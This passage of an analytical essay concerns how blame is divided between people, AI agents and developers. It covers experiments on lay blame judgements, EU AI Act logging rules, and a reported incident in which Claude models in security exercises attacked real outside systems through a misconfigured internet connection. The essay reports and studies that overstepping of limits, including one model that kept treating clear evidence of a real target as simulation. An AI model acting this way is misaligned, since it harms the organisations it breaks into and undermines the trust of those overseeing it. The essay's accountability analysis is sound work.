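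The proposal is right that foreseeability can differ between routes. The percentage is much harder to defend, mainly because it relies on hindsight. The 0.82 figure uses the whole record, including the patient's later decline, which the clinician could not have known about at step 10. The effect of hindsight can be large. In the earlier example, a patient became critical under treatment 1. Given that outcome, and assuming that more noise never lowers a variable's value, treatment 2 would certainly have left the patient stable. Before the outcome was known, treatment 2 would only have raised the chance of being stable from 20 to 50 percent. A judgement about foreseeability should use the comparison available before the outcome was known.

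Leaving out the AI's part also roughly amounts to assuming that the clinician expected the AI's later recommendations to be the ones in the record, which the clinician had not seen. It therefore doesn't describe a clinician who is ignorant of how the AI will respond. Such a clinician has to weigh several possible responses, as Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame requires.

The number also depends on the order of the decomposition. Suppose vasopressors alone, with all the later actions as recorded, would have raised the probability of success by 0.2. The opposite order would then assign 0.62 of the 0.82 to the later actions. If the AI's share of the later actions' contribution stayed the same, the clinician's blame would drop to about 56 percent, although nobody had done or known anything different.

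Some effects cannot be divided into shares of blame. If the AI's later responses would have undone some of the benefit of overriding it, its part might be −20 percent, and leaving that part out would give the clinician 120 percent of the blame. Mahale had the same problem with a plan to rank an agent's steps by the proportion of each step's effect that passes through later steps. In a small test case, a step had a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of 0.40, so the mediated part was 4/3 of the total and the step would rank above one whose entire effect was mediated. Opposing effects like these might arise when a document retrieved for a loan decision directly supports approval but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Mahale now excludes such steps from the ranking and reports how many there are.

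Finally, a percentage of the blame doesn't show how much blame there is. If any competent clinician would have accepted the recommendation, there is no blame for accepting it, and 73.5 percent of that is still zero. The remaining 26.5 percent doesn't measure the blame of the AI or its developer either, because it covers only how the AI would have responded later and leaves out the recommendation at step 10 that the clinician accepted.

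The decomposition seems more useful as a source of questions for investigators. It shows that part of the effect ran through the AI's later behaviour, so they can ask what training the hospital gave its staff about that behaviour.

### How people judge a user and an AI

Carro and Lagnado's study, published in March 2026, shows how untrained people make these judgements. In five online experiments, participants from the UK and the US read a fictional story in which a user, an AI system and a hacking attack on bank accounts formed a causal chain. They rated, from 0 to 100, each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

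In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money and an AI that chose to do so by hacking. They gave the AI 80 for causality and the user 42. The next two experiments varied who decided what, and then swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Each version had between about 50 and 85 participants. The table gives the human's average first and the AI's second:

| Version of the story | Causality | Blame | Likelihood of losses without them |
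|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders hacking, AI carries it out | 82 / 62 | 87 / 47 | 24 / 22 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 / 80 | 50 / 74 | 41 / 19 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 / 78 | 49 / 73 | 48 / 29 |
| AI orders hacking, human carries it out | 84 / 56 | 87 / 57 | 23 / 31 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 93 / 27 | 94 / 26 | 22 / 46 |

To compare the ratings with a formal measure, we can subtract the last column from 100 to get a rough estimate of how much participants thought each party raised the probability of the losses. When the human asked for money and the AI chose hacking, the result is 59 for the human and 81 for the AI, fairly close to the causality ratings of 51 and 80. The two causality ratings add up to between 120 and 144 in every version, so participants did not divide a fixed total, and their ratings resemble Chockler and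 Halpern's degrees more than Shapley shares.

The agreement disappears when the human orders the hacking, because the estimates for the two parties hardly differ but the ratings do. The disagreement is even clearer when the roles are swapped. The causal graph is the same whether a human or an AI carries out an order to hack, and participants gave almost the same estimates of what would have happened without that party (23 and 22). Yet they rated the human's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. No measure based only on the equations can reproduce this difference, because the equations do not record which party is human.

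Hart and Honoré's doctrine fits this pattern better. A human who orders an attack gets most of the blame when an AI carries it out, as if the AI were a tool. When the AI chooses the illegal means itself, the human's blame falls from 87 to 50, so the AI's choice seems to weaken the causal chain without breaking it. A human's choice seems to weaken it more, since an AI that asked for money received only 26 of the blame when a human chose the illegal means. That comparison is imperfect because the requester also changed from a human to an AI.

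Giving the AI still more autonomy made little difference. Its causality rating was no higher when it developed its own goal of gaining power and then decided to hack than when the user had set the goal. In the first experiment, 26 percent of participants' open-ended explanations referred to intention or foreseeability, 20 percent to autonomy and 18 percent to breaking norms.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the company skipped the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal, about equally in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, particularly when the user had only asked for money, but hardly affected the AI's.

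The last experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the attack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causality rating fell from 51 to 25 and their blame rating from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Shapley values have a similar weakness. If a user and an AI are both necessary for a harm, each gets 1/2, but the user's share drops to 1/3 if we describe the AI as two necessary components. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be 1 for every party under either description.

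These results come from variations on one story, and the participants were neither judges nor jurors. Separate groups of people also judged the whole and the divided AI. The study is still relevant to law because, as Carro and Lagnado point out, decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. But it gives no evidence that common sense about AI is correct. The last experiment suggests that a lawyer could make a user seem less responsible by describing the software in more detail.

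### A misconfiguration and the models that acted on it

A real case raises the same difficulties. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to obtain secret information from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and in seven runs they attacked real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the misconfiguration was inside a third party's evaluation environment, and the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards.

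The models responded to the connection differently. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model at first concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped.

Let M be the misconfiguration, A the model's response and Y the entry into an outside system. The graph has the same shape as the fund's:

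M → A, M → Y and A → Y.

The misconfiguration affects the model's response because it changes what the model finds. It also affects the outcome directly, because an attack can reach an outside system only through the connection:

| | Model stands down | Model attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated as intended | No entry | No entry |
| Connected to the internet | No entry | Entry |

Anthropic says that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Even with the connection, a model that stopped would not have entered any system. By the but-for test, the isolation failure and the model's actions are therefore each a full cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1.

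The path-specific effect through the model depends on how we describe its action. Suppose the action is "attack an outside system". An isolated model would not have done this, because it would have found no outside system to attack. The necessary indirect effect is then 1 and the sufficient one is 0, so the model's share is 1 or 0 depending on the order of switching, and the average over the orders is 1/2. Now suppose the action is "attack the company named in the exercise", which is a reasonable description of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model would have done that in an isolated environment too, against the fictional company. None of the misconfiguration's effect then passes through the model, and its share is 0 in either order, even though its attack was necessary for the entry.

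Listing more causes changes the shares again. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The decision to run the tests without safeguards was therefore a third necessary condition, and equal division would reduce each share to 1/3, even though nothing about the misconfiguration or the models would have changed.

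Better evidence about the models' part comes from Anthropic's re-runs, in which researchers edited the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and let the model continue from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. When the signs that the system was real were made stronger, the share of continuations in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The model still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of continuations, about as often as before. When the transcript included a plain statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never followed the original plan, although in 22 percent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

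A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. In a simulated copy of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

These figures show that other responses were possible and that clearer instructions would have helped. They do not give the probability that the real incident would have been avoided, because editing the transcript leaves the model's earlier actions in place, and in the longer continuations another Claude model supplied the results of the tested model's actions. The research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack on most re-runs.

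Establishing what an agent knew is even harder than establishing causation. In July Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September it said that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be evidence of a real system, whereas the model had clearly said so about only 1 percent during the incident itself. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its behaviour reckless, but found no evidence that the model knew it was being dishonest.

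A court would ask about the people, whether or not a model can sensibly be blamed. Isolation is a precaution against what the models did, so their choices would be a poor excuse for whoever left the connection open, just as the thief was a poor excuse for the decorator. The misconfiguration does not excuse the models' training either, since Anthropic itself says that Claude should behave appropriately when other protections fail. The division of damages between the companies would depend on their contracts and on how careful each had been, and the graph includes neither. The account of the incident also comes from one of those companies, describing its own conduct. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

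### What the records would have to contain

Anthropic could do these experiments because it had kept the transcripts and could still run the models. Attribution in other cases would need at least the following records:

| Record | Why attribution needs it |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent received before each decision, including instructions, memories and tool results | A missing input that also predicts the outcome can make an irrelevant action look harmful |
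| Every action in order, including failed and blocked ones | Investigators have to know which steps came before the one they change |
| The random draws and the sampling method | Without them, a re-run shows how often something happens but not what this run would have done |
| Versions of the model, tools, software and hardware | A different version may respond differently to the same input |
| Files, databases and other external state | The re-run has to start from the situation the agent faced |

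Mahale's draft specification groups its requirements into levels. At the lowest level above current practice, an auditor can put the steps of a decision in order, which most monitoring software already allows. At the next level, an investigator can re-run a step with a changed action and the original random draws. At the highest level, the attribution can withstand a challenge from an opponent. Mahale considers the move from ordering steps to re-running them the important one, because nobody can calculate which component made the difference without re-running them. No company has tried to follow the specification, so its costs are unknown. Customers of hosted models could not follow all of it because they cannot save the random draws.

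These records leave out some of the evidence needed to assign blame. They show what the agent received and did, but a court would also want to know what people had learned beforehand from safety tests and warnings after earlier incidents, and why anyone turned a safeguard off. The logs of the agent's behaviour could be identical whether a developer ignored a bad test result or never ran the test.

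### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. Only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum log contents, which includes the times of each use and the input data that led to a match.

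Article 12 does not mention random draws, model versions or complete inputs. A provider could decide that some of these are relevant to the three purposes, but the article does not require it to log enough to re-run a decision. As Mahale notes, the technical documentation that the Act also requires describes how a system's components fit together in general, not how they interacted on one occasion. Technical standards may add detail, but the Commission has only asked the standards bodies for a logging standard that covers the elements in Article 12. A draft standard was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but its text is not public.

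Companies may also delete the records too soon. Mahale reports that they must keep technical documentation for ten years but can delete logs after as little as six months. Anthropic did not find one of the four Claude incidents, from January 2026, until August. It still had the transcript, though not because of the Act's retention rule. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs left to examine.

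The Article 12 duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were delayed because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

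An agent already in use may be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems released before the new date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers update AI agents often, so many will probably lose this exemption, but that may depend on which updates count as significant design changes.

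The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that an affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the uses in Annex III, except those in critical infrastructure.

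Mahale argues that the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. That would leave sixteen months in which people can demand explanations but nobody has to keep the logs that could support them. The deferral doesn't cover Article 86 itself, but it does cover the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to those systems. The exemption for systems already in use also refers to the whole Act, not just to the record-keeping rules. So it seems doubtful that someone refused a loan today could rely on Article 86, though a court might read it differently.

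Even when the right applies, the explanation does not have to include the AI's causal share. A bank could explain that an AI system scored the application, that a loan officer followed the score, and that low income was the main reason for the refusal. It would not have to show which retrieved document or tool call changed the result. Estimating a path-specific effect could help describe the AI's "role" more precisely, but the bank would need records that the Act does not require. Neither article covers the fund's trading agent, because Annex III does not list trading.

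Mahale also points to the duty in Article 73 to investigate serious incidents. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects existing evidence but does not specify what evidence a company must create.

A law could also avoid the question of shares by making developers liable for any harm their models do to outsiders, whatever else contributed to it. An organisation that a model had broken into would then probably not need to separate the model's contribution from that of a misconfiguration. The division could still matter if the developer later tried to recover some of the damages from the company that had left the connection open.
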